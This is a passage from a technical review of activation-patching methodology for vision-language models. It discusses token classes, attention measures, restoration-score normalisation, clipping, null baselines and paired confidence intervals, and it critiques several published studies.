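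They also enlarged every patched region by adding nearby tokens. The horizontal-axis labels then covered 2.6 times as many tokens, but the restoration score rose by only 0.067. For the legend, the number of tokens roughly doubled and the score rose by 0.013, because the smaller patch already had nearly the full effect. Doubling the size of a patch can therefore add a lot or almost nothing, so dividing an effect by the number of tokens does not make two patches comparable.

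### Sink, dead and alive tokens

Some image tokens contain almost nothing about the picture. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, compared the vectors entering the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B across 10,000 pictures and sorted them into three classes:

- Sink tokens have nearly the same vector in every picture. They include the attention sinks that Kang and colleagues identified, as well as tokens with unusually large norms in the image encoder.
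- Dead tokens, about 30 percent of the total, are also nearly the same in every picture, but attract little attention.
- Alive tokens, about 60 percent, vary with the picture and lie closer to the vectors of words.

Fan and colleagues then deleted tokens from the input and averaged the model's scores over four groups of benchmarks. The average was 52.7 with all tokens, 53.7 without the dead tokens, and 52.8 without the sinks. It fell to 50.1 when they deleted randomly chosen alive tokens, equal in number to the dead ones. Nearly all of the improvement from deleting dead tokens came from tasks in which the model must locate a described object, where the score rose from 54.0 to 57.7.

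Patching between two pictures can change very little at sink and dead tokens, because their states are nearly the same in both runs. Only the alive tokens, about 346 of LLaVA's 576 image tokens, can carry much of the patch's effect, and even these overlap in content. Randomly deleting alive tokens must have removed about half of them, yet it lowered scores by only 2.6 points on average.

This correction does not apply to every model. Fan and colleagues found the same clusters in LLaVA-1.5-13B but not in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. They also did not sort text tokens this way. A prompt contains template markers and words such as "the" that may contribute little to the answer, so a raw count probably overstates the size of the text group as well.

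### Average attention and total attention

Group size also affects comparisons of attention. Shanbhag and colleagues plotted how much attention the last position of PaliGemma-3B gives to image and text tokens, and concluded that the model relies on text in most layers. The text values lie between 0.0047 and 0.0061. The image values range from 0.0002 to a peak of 0.0013 in layer 16.

The plot's caption describes these values as means per token, but the peak of 0.0013 is too high for that. A position's attention weights add up to one, so the mean over 1,024 image tokens can be at most 1/1,024, or about 0.00098. The paper's appendix instead defines the measure as a sum over each group. The two sums should then add up to about one, unless nearly all the attention went to positions outside both groups, but the plotted values add up to less than 0.01. The plot therefore does not establish which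 stream receives more attention.

Shanbhag and colleagues do not give the number of text tokens for PaliGemma2-10B, but their figures are consistent if there are eight. With eight text tokens and 1,024 image tokens, the attention in each row adds up to one.

| Attention from | Mean per image token | Mean per text token | Total to image | Total to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image positions | 0.000504 | 0.060547 | 0.516 | 0.484 |
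| Text positions | 0.000255 | 0.092346 | 0.261 | 0.739 |

Image positions attend 120 times as much to the average text token as to the average image token, but they attend slightly more to the image as a whole than to the text. Text positions attend 362 times as much to text as to the image per token, but less than three times as much in total.

The corresponding figures for PaliGemma-3B are consistent only if two of the labels are switched. With the labels as printed, the attention from text positions to the image would total about 43, when it cannot exceed 1. With the labels switched, image positions give 66 percent of their attention to the image and 34 percent to the text, even though the mean attention per text token is 65 times the mean per image token.

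Mean attention per token measures how strongly the model attends to a typical token in a stream, and total attention measures how much of its attention goes to the whole stream. Neither measures how much the answer depends on that stream, because attention to a sink token adds to the total but carries little content.

### Matching numbers, shares and curves

A researcher could compare the image and text streams by patching the same number of tokens in each. If the question has 12 tokens, the researcher would patch all 12, then patch 12 random image tokens and repeat the random draw many times. This test shows whether a typical text token has more effect than a typical image token. It does not show which stream matters more, because the text patch covers the whole question while the image patch covers only about 2 percent of LLaVA's 576 image tokens. If a red car occupies 50 of those tokens,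 about a third of the draws will miss it. Patching the same share of each stream, such as a quarter, would make the comparison more equal, but a quarter of the question is only three tokens, which may or may not include the one important word.

Patching a whole stream avoids this sampling problem. It tests whether the stream's states are together sufficient or necessary, which is usually what researchers mean when they ask whether a model depends on its image or its text. Reporting the number of tokens in each group would let readers see how uneven the comparison was, but not how many of those tokens produced the effect.

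To get that information, a researcher would plot full curves over *k*, patching 1, 2, 4, 8 and more tokens from each stream, once in ranked order and once in many random orders, and showing the effect against both the number and the share of tokens patched. The ranked curve shows how few tokens can be enough, and the random curve shows how widely the information is spread. If the two curves are nearly the same, the tokens are close to interchangeable. In the earlier example with one decisive word, the ranked text curve would reach its maximum at one token, while the random curve would rise steadily until all 12 tokens were patched.

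For text curves, the readout position has to stay out of the patched group, or *k*50 would be 1 in the late layers of any model. Text and image edits can also differ greatly in size. Changing "left" to "right" in a question alters one text token, so *k*50 is also 1 before the first layer, whereas mirroring the picture alters hundreds of image tokens. The text curve becomes informative only in later layers, once attention has carried the change to other words.

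## How to put image and text effects on one scale

Plotting effect against the number of patched tokens also requires a unit for the effect. Studies of the image and text streams measure effects in logits, probabilities, flipped answers or KL divergence, and then divide them by different quantities. The choice of unit and divisor can change which of two patches has the larger effect, even on the same model runs.

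### What each formula divides by

In the table, Δ is the logit difference between two competing answers, and P is the probability of the donor's answer. R(*ℓ*) is the share of lost answers recovered by restoring clean image states at layer *ℓ*, and R(in) is the share recovered by restoring them at the language model's input. ρ(*ℓ*) is the share of correct answers that stay correct when gray-image states replace the image states at layer *ℓ*.

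| Measure | Formula | Divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Raw change in logit difference | Δ patched − Δ corrupted | Nothing |
| Indirect effect over total effect | (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted) | The change in Δ from altering the input |
| Restoration score in probability | (P patched − P corrupted) / (P clean − P corrupted) | The change in P from altering the input |
| Share of the full-sequence effect | Flips from one stream / flips from all positions | The number of answers that the full patch flips |
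| Ceiling correction | R(*ℓ*) / R(in) | The largest repair the image patch achieves |
| Floor correction | (ρ(*ℓ*) − ρ(0)) / (1 − ρ(0)) | The share of answers that depend on the picture |

Liu and colleagues use raw changes to compare groups of components, but divide by the total effect when they select those components. Zhang and Nanda also divide logit differences by the total effect, as does *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* does the same with probabilities.

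The share of the full-sequence effect is a measure from the color-swap experiments of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the image patch flipped 57 of 100 answers, which is 70 percent of the 82 that the full patch flipped. The percentage leaves out examples that the full patch did not flip. The image and text shares, here 70 and 0 percent, don't have to add up to 100 percent because some answers flip only when both streams change.

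The ceiling and floor corrections come from Bhutani and colleagues. The ceiling correction makes little difference in their data. Restoring the image states at layer 0 recovered 91 to 100 percent of the answers, and the correction moved no image crossing on MMBench by more than 0.22 layers.

The floor matters much more. On GQA, 4 percent of Gemma 4's correct answers survived a gray image at layer 0, compared with 81 percent of Qwen3.5's. If 90 percent survive at some later layer in both models, the corrected value is 0.90 for Gemma 4 and 0.47 for Qwen3.5. The correction is reasonable, because answers that survive without the picture can't be used to tell when the model stops using it. But Qwen3.5's denominator is only 0.19, so an error of 2 points in the measured share becomes an error of more than 10 points in the corrected value.

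Bhutani and colleagues correct image restoration for a ceiling and text restoration for a floor. Using different corrections has little effect on their results because their ceilings are close to 1 and their text floors are close to 0. With lower ceilings or higher floors, it could create an asymmetry between the streams. Suppose a full repair brings back 80 percent of the answers, 20 percent are right with no repair, and the image and text patches each reach 50 percent. The ceiling correction gives the image 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.63, and the floor correction gives the text (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.38. Subtracting the same floor and dividing by the same range gives both streams (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5.

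The size of a patching effect also depends on which examples are in the denominator. In the encoders of four models, restoring the 16 highest-ranked image tokens repaired 3.6 to 8.1 percent of all the cases that Bhutani and colleagues evaluated. The same repairs make up 23.9 to 46.9 percent of the cases in which the model answered correctly with the clean picture and incorrectly with the degraded one.

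### How division can reverse a ranking

In a hypothetical example, a researcher measures the effect of patching image tokens on pairs of inputs that differ in the picture, and the effect of patching text tokens on pairs that differ in the question.

| Patch | Effect in logits | Total effect in logits | Restoration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1.6 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Text | 3.2 | 8 | 0.4 |

The text patch has the larger effect in logits, but the image patch has the higher restoration score. The logit effect measures how far a patch shifts the model's preference between answers. A shift of 3.2 logits would overturn a 3-logit lead for another answer, but a shift of 1.6 would not. The restoration score measures how much of the input change's effect the patched positions can reproduce at that layer.

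Neither ranking shows which stream the model relies on more. The total effects of 2 and 8 depend on the edits, and a drastic change to a question may have more effect than a subtle change to a picture. Golovanevsky and colleagues' comparison of corrupted pictures and corrupted text in BLIP has the same problem.

If both patches use the same donor and recipient, they have the same total effect, and dividing by it cannot change their order for that pair. It can still change their order in an average over pairs:

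| Pair | Total effect | Image effect | Text effect | Image score | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 10 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Mean of the two scores | | | | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Summed effects / summed totals | 11 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 0.26 | 0.56 |

Averaging the scores gives both pairs equal weight, even though the input change hardly affected the model in pair A. Dividing the summed effects by the summed totals gives pair B ten times the weight of pair A. A paper that reports "the mean restoration score" needs to specify which calculation it used.

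Pairs with a total effect near zero can produce extreme scores. If changing the image moves the logit difference by 0.05 and a patch moves it by 0.2, the score is 4. If the total effect is −0.05 instead, the same patch scores −4. A few such pairs can dominate the average score.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* reduces this risk by keeping only examples in which the model gives the expected answer to each of the two questions. The logit difference then has opposite signs in the two runs, so the total effect always has the same sign, although it can still be small. Setting a minimum total effect before patching would remove the remaining unstable scores. It would also restrict the result to inputs where the model responds strongly to the change, so the number of excluded pairs matters too.

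### The same patch under different output measures

Suppose that the recipient picture shows a blue banana, the donor picture shows a yellow one, and the model can answer only "blue", "yellow" or "gray". The recipient run gives "blue" a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.05 each. The donor run gives "yellow" 0.90 and the others 0.05 each. Three patches produce the following outputs:

| | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
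|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of blue / yellow / gray | 0.05 / 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.45 / 0.05 |
| Restoration score, logit difference | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Restoration score, probability of "yellow" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Changed to the donor's answer | Yes | No | No |
| Changed to any other answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| KL divergence from the recipient run | 2.46 | 2.46 | 0.42 |

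Patch B transfers nothing about yellow bananas and only removes the preference for "blue", yet it gets half of the full score in logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a corrupted run usually favors the wrong answer, so any damage that pushes the output toward uniform also raises the right answer relative to the wrong one. They recommend checking the two logits separately. In a comparison of image and text streams, this error would favor whichever patch does more general damage, which could easily be a text patch that includes the readout position.

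KL divergence, which has no upper limit, has the opposite weakness. It gives patches A and B the same value because it measures the size of a change but not its direction.

A large KL effect also means different things in different experiments. Zhang and Nanda start from a corrupted run and measure how much a patch reduces the divergence from the clean run, so a large effect means the patch repaired the output. Shanbhag and colleagues start from a clean run and measure how much a patch increases the divergence, so a large effect means the output got worse. They never vary the input, so they have no total effect to divide by.

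Patch C adds nothing to a count of flips, although it closes almost the whole gap between the two colors. The count also depends on how a flip is defined. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* describes its flips as changes from one expected color to the other, but its formula counts any change in the top answer, which would include patch B.

Probability exaggerates effects near the point where two answers are equally likely and compresses them elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. This can change which tokens look important. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on prompts about facts, and compared the summed effects at the last token of the subject with those at its middle tokens:

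| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise corruption, the last token has a larger effect than the middle tokens when measured in probability, but a smaller one when measured in logits. A comparison between image and text positions could reverse in the same way.

Probabilities can also conceal harmful components, because they cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda tested a model on completing sentences with the right name, and restored one attention head that is known to lower the right answer's logit. With the names swapped, the right answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The head's effect on probability was −0.022, which missed their detection threshold of about −0.027, but its effect on logit difference stood out.

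Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to compute several measures, since each is easy to compute once the runs are done, and to trust logit difference most when the results differ. This is sensible for a pair of images with two known answers. For comparing streams, we suggest adding the total probability of all answers outside the pair, which would distinguish patch B from patch C.

### Two published disagreements

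In the localization test with noise images in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, one text patch has a restoration score of 0.08 but an accuracy of 100 percent. The model usually answered "center", which lowers the restoration score, but accuracy compares only the four permitted directions. The right direction was among the model's five most likely tokens in 295 of the 400 patched runs, so the information was present but rarely determined the output. When the prompt listed the four directions, the restoration score rose to 0.80 and accuracy stayed at 100 percent.

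Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The accuracy shows that the text states hold the shape's position, while the score shows that the patch did not reproduce the clean run's output. The clean run is a poor reference in the many examples where it also answered "center", because the correct direction must then have had a probability below one half, which makes the score's denominator small.

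The early-to-late patches of Shanbhag and colleagues contain a stranger disagreement, between the logit of the correct answer and the loss.

| Model and patched stream | Source layers | Change in answer logit | Loss before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, image | 2–4 | +0.65 | 19.58 → 20.18 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, text | 2–4 | −13.76 | 19.57 → 12.09 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, image | 2–6 | +3.51 | 12.26 → 9.77 |
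| PaliGemma2-10B, text | 2–6 | −16.70 | 12.26 → 76.71 |

In Qwen2-VL-2B, the image patch improves the logit but worsens the loss, while the text patch does the reverse. In PaliGemma2-10B, the two measures agree.

A short calculation shows how the Qwen results could arise. The loss on a token is

loss = log Σ exp(all logits) − logit of that token

so the logit and the loss of the same token add up to the first term, which measures the overall height of the logits. If both columns describe the same token, this term was 15.79 + 19.57 = 35.36 before the text patch and 2.03 + 12.09 = 14.12 after it. The answer's logit fell by almost 14, but the overall height fell by more than 21, so the answer became more probable. If the loss instead describes a different token, the two columns measure different things and there is nothing to reconcile.

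The loss can also mislead. In PaliGemma2-10B, the image patch lowers the loss enough to multiply the scored token's probability by 12, but this only raises the probability from about 5 in a million to 57 in a million.

### What clipping hides

*Pathways* clips its restoration scores to the range from 0 to 1. The paper attributes values outside this range to numerical instability, for example when the total effect is extremely small. Clipping limits the influence of such cases, since a score of 4 becomes 1. But scores outside the range can also reflect real effects of the patch. A negative score means the patch pushed the model away from the donor's answer, and a score above 1 means it pushed the model further toward that answer than the donor's own input did.

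Clipping also biases averages. Suppose a text patch scores +0.5 on half of the examples and −0.5 on the other half, while an image patch scores 0.2 on all of them. The true averages are 0 for text and 0.2 for the image. Clipping raises the −0.5 scores to 0, so the text average becomes 0.25 and text ranks above the image.

A published average can therefore be hard to interpret. For spatial relations in photographs, *Pathways* reports a restoration score of 1.00 after the text patch into noise, although 5.1 percent of the answers were wrong. If the researchers clipped each example's score, the wrong answers must have averaged about 0.9 or more. If they clipped only the final average, scores above 1 could have offset low ones. The near-zero text scores for recognizing shapes are easier to trust, because clipped scores can average near zero only if almost no example has a sizable positive score,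 though many could have been negative before clipping.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* keeps negative scores and uses them to identify "suppressing" attention heads, whose patches move the answer away from the donor's. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring half of the helpful components and none of the suppressing ones may seem to recover the full effect or more. Reporting the median of the unclipped scores, with the shares below 0 and above 1, would limit the influence of unstable pairs without discarding this information.

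### Dividing by tokens or by distance

Patching image tokens usually changes more positions, and vectors with larger norms, than patching text tokens. One possible adjustment is to divide each effect by the number of tokens or by the size of the change. Dividing by the number of tokens works if the tokens' contributions are additive. The result is then the average contribution per token, which is useful for deciding how many tokens a model should keep.

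When token contributions are not additive, the average effect per token depends on how many tokens the researcher patches. Restoring all 576 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 recovers nearly all of the repairable answers, or about 0.17 percentage points per token. Restoring the 16 highest-ranked tokens in the encoder recovers at least 23.9 percent, or about 1.5 points per token. Part of this gap comes from choosing the best tokens, but the full set also contains those tokens, and most of the other 560 add little once those 16 are restored.

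Patching several layers together can have the opposite result. When Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 or 10 neighboring MLP layers at once, the peak effect was respectively 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the layers one by one. Dividing the joint effect by the number of layers would overstate what each layer does alone.

For groups of attention and MLP components, Liu and colleagues found that the size of the joint effect was 0.07 to 0.69 times the summed sizes of the individual effects, with a mean of 0.32. They interpret this as redundancy. However, their sum ignores signs, so the ratio would also fall below 1 if helpful and harmful components cancelled. In correct answers, 61 to 83 percent of the individual effects in the grounding pathway were positive. If all effects were equally large and added up perfectly, cancellation alone would give ratios between 0.22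 and 0.66. The ratio therefore cannot distinguish redundancy from cancellation, but it does rule out treating the joint effect as a count of equal contributions.

Dividing by the size of the state change has a clearer justification for small changes. If *g* is the gradient of the output measure and *d* is the difference between the donor's and recipient's states, the effect is approximately

*g* · *d* = ‖*g*‖ · ‖*d*‖ · cos φ

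where φ is the angle between them. Dividing by ‖*d*‖ leaves the sensitivity of the output to a change in that direction. A full patch is rarely a small change, though, and its effect may hardly grow until it crosses a threshold.

Dividing a patch's effect by the length of the change it makes, ‖*d*‖, causes another problem when image and text states differ in length. Suppose that an image state of length 100 and a text state of length 10 each turn by 60 degrees without changing length, and that each patch moves the output by 2 logits. The changes have lengths 100 and 10, so the image effect is 0.02 logits per unit and the text effect is 0.2. Yet the next layer rescales both states before using them, so both patches turn its input by the same angle. Dividing instead by the relative change, which is ‖*d*‖ divided by the length of the recipient's state, gives both patches an effect of 2.

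For groups of tokens, the researcher must also choose how to combine the lengths of the individual tokens' changes. If every token changes by the same amount, the total for 576 image tokens is 48 times the total for 12 text tokens when she adds the lengths, but about 7 times when she joins each group's changes into one long vector and measures its length.

Results from Bhutani and colleagues suggest that how much a token's state changes is a poor predictor of its effect on the answer. In LLaVA-1.5, recovering half of the answers took about 209 image tokens when they were restored in order of how much their states had changed, compared with 127 in random order. In the other four models, ordering by size of change was only somewhat better than random.

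A direct test of both kinds of division is to apply the patch at partial strength. The researcher replaces the recipient's state with

recipient + *a* · (donor − recipient)

for several values of *a* between 0 and 1, and plots the effect. If the line is straight for both streams, dividing by the size of the change is fair over that range. If one curve is flat until *a* = 0.7 and then jumps, no single slope describes it. The mixed states may be unlike anything the model normally computes, so a strange curve could also come from the mixing.

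### Patches that should do nothing

A small effect is hard to interpret without knowing how much an irrelevant patch changes the output. The simplest baseline is a self-patch, which pastes a run's own states back into it and should leave the output unchanged, apart from rounding. A self-patch also has no effect if the patching code never ran, so Bhutani and colleagues added checks that must produce an effect. Setting the states at each patched location to zero had to change at least one answer, and restoring all the clean states at the earliest location had to reproduce the clean answer.

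Patching from a donor with the same answer as the recipient tests for general disruption. For example, a researcher could patch states from a run on one photograph of a yellow banana into a run on another. If the model stops answering "yellow", the patch has damaged something other than the color. Image and text patches each need this test, since mixing the image states of two photographs may be more disruptive than mixing the text states.

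Zhang (2026) ran what amounts to such a baseline in *Encoded but Disconnected*, though for a different stated purpose. Zhang studied wrong answers by LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B to yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures. In 68 to 91 percent of these errors, the logit lens showed the right answer as the top token at some middle layer. To test whether that information affected the output, Zhang patched in residual-stream states from a question the model had answered correctly and counted how often the wrong answer became right.

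Zhang used only "strict" pairs, in which the two questions have different right answers. This avoids an answer transplant, where the patch simply copies "yes" into the recipient from a donor whose right answer is "yes". But the restriction causes a problem when there are only two possible answers. If the recipient's right answer is "yes" and the model wrongly says "no", the model correctly says "no" for a strict donor. Both runs then output "no", so there is no reason to expect the patch to produce "yes".

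The patches flipped 0 of 50 answers in LLaVA, 0 of 44 in Qwen and at most 1 of 50 at any single location in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the right answer in the middle layers does not causally affect the output. The design cannot support that conclusion, because it replaces the recipient's state with one that favors the existing wrong answer. The results are still useful as a null baseline, since they show that pasting in a state that favors the answer the model already gives rarely disrupts the output, with upper confidence limits between 7.1 and 10.6 percent. Questions with three or more options would allow a donor whose answer differs from both the recipient's right answer and its wrong one.

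One attention head in InternVL3 was an exception, with 13 flips in 50 pairs. Zhang repeated the test on 50 new pairs and added controls:

| Patch | Flips in 50 pairs |
|---|---|
| Donor's output for the head | 16 |
| Random vector of the same length | 7 |
| Zero vector | 5 |
| A different head in the same layer | 0 |
| A head in another layer | 3 |

Without the random-vector control, the head would seem to account for 32 percent of the answers. But a random vector, which carries no information, flips almost half as many answers as the donor's vector. This control shows how much of the effect depends on what the donor supplies. The controls on other heads look cleaner, but they show only that this head is sensitive.

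An unrelated donor, unlike a donor with the same answer, measures the effect of losing the original answer. In the banana experiment, it could be a picture of purple grapes. Its states would lower the score of "blue" without supporting "yellow", so any rise in the score of "yellow" minus that of "blue" would come from this loss. Subtracting the rise removes the false credit that patch B received in the earlier example. Dai and colleagues did the same subtraction with the share of valid answers in their card task.

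Researchers may also want to measure how much the output varies under changes that shouldn't matter, such as re-saving the image or rewording the question. Repeating the same run isn't enough, because the output doesn't vary with deterministic decoding and fixed numerical precision. Shanbhag and colleagues' "natural baseline", which they don't define, can't replace this measurement because two of their image patches had smaller effects.

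### Intervals for a paired difference

A study that compares image and text patching needs an interval for the difference between their effects, because separate error bars can be misleading. If an image patch scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three pictures and a text patch scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on the same pictures, the ranges overlap widely, but the image patch scores 0.1 higher on every picture.

Zhang's controls show how much pairing can matter. Patching in the donor's output produced 16 flips in 50 pairs, and patching in the random vector produced 7. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.056 for this difference, but it treats the two sets of results as independent, although they come from the same 50 pairs. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which the two patches disagree. Its exact p-value would be 0.004 if all 7 random flips were among the 16 and 0.09 if none were, but the overlap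 can't be determined from the published totals.

Several measurements often come from one image, and these are not independent either. Bhutani and colleagues asked the same question with the options in different orders and took the majority result for each image, counting ties as failures. They also tested up to three corruptions per image, so the 61 to 85 images for each model gave 128 to 167 cases. If two cases from one image always had the same outcome, treating them as independent would make an interval about 30 percent too narrow.

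They resampled whole images to avoid this. Applied to a difference between streams, the procedure would be:

1. For each image, average the effect of the image patch over all its cases, do the same for the text patch, and subtract.
2. Draw as many images as the original sample contains, at random and with replacement. Each image brings all its cases and both patches.
3. Recompute the average difference. If the effects are ratios of sums, recompute the numerators and denominators from the drawn images.
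4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

The number of patched runs is a poor guide to the width of this interval. Zhang reports zero flips in 12,600 runs on individual heads in Qwen, but these runs reuse about 50 pairs across many heads, layers and positions. The stated design of 21 layers, 3 positions, 32 heads and 50 pairs would give 100,800 runs, not 12,600, and the paper's appendix mentions one flip.

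Resampling images covers uncertainty about the pictures but not about the choice of models. Bhutani and colleagues' gray-image test predicted image crossings 2.12 layers more accurately than assuming the same relative depth in every model. When they resampled the seven models, the interval for this advantage ran from 1.03 to 3.51 layers. A method based on leaving out one model at a time gave an interval of 0.05 to 4.18 layers. A claim that vision-language models in general favor one stream needs an interval that accounts for the choice of models. With three models, as in the early-to-late experiments, that interval would be very wide.
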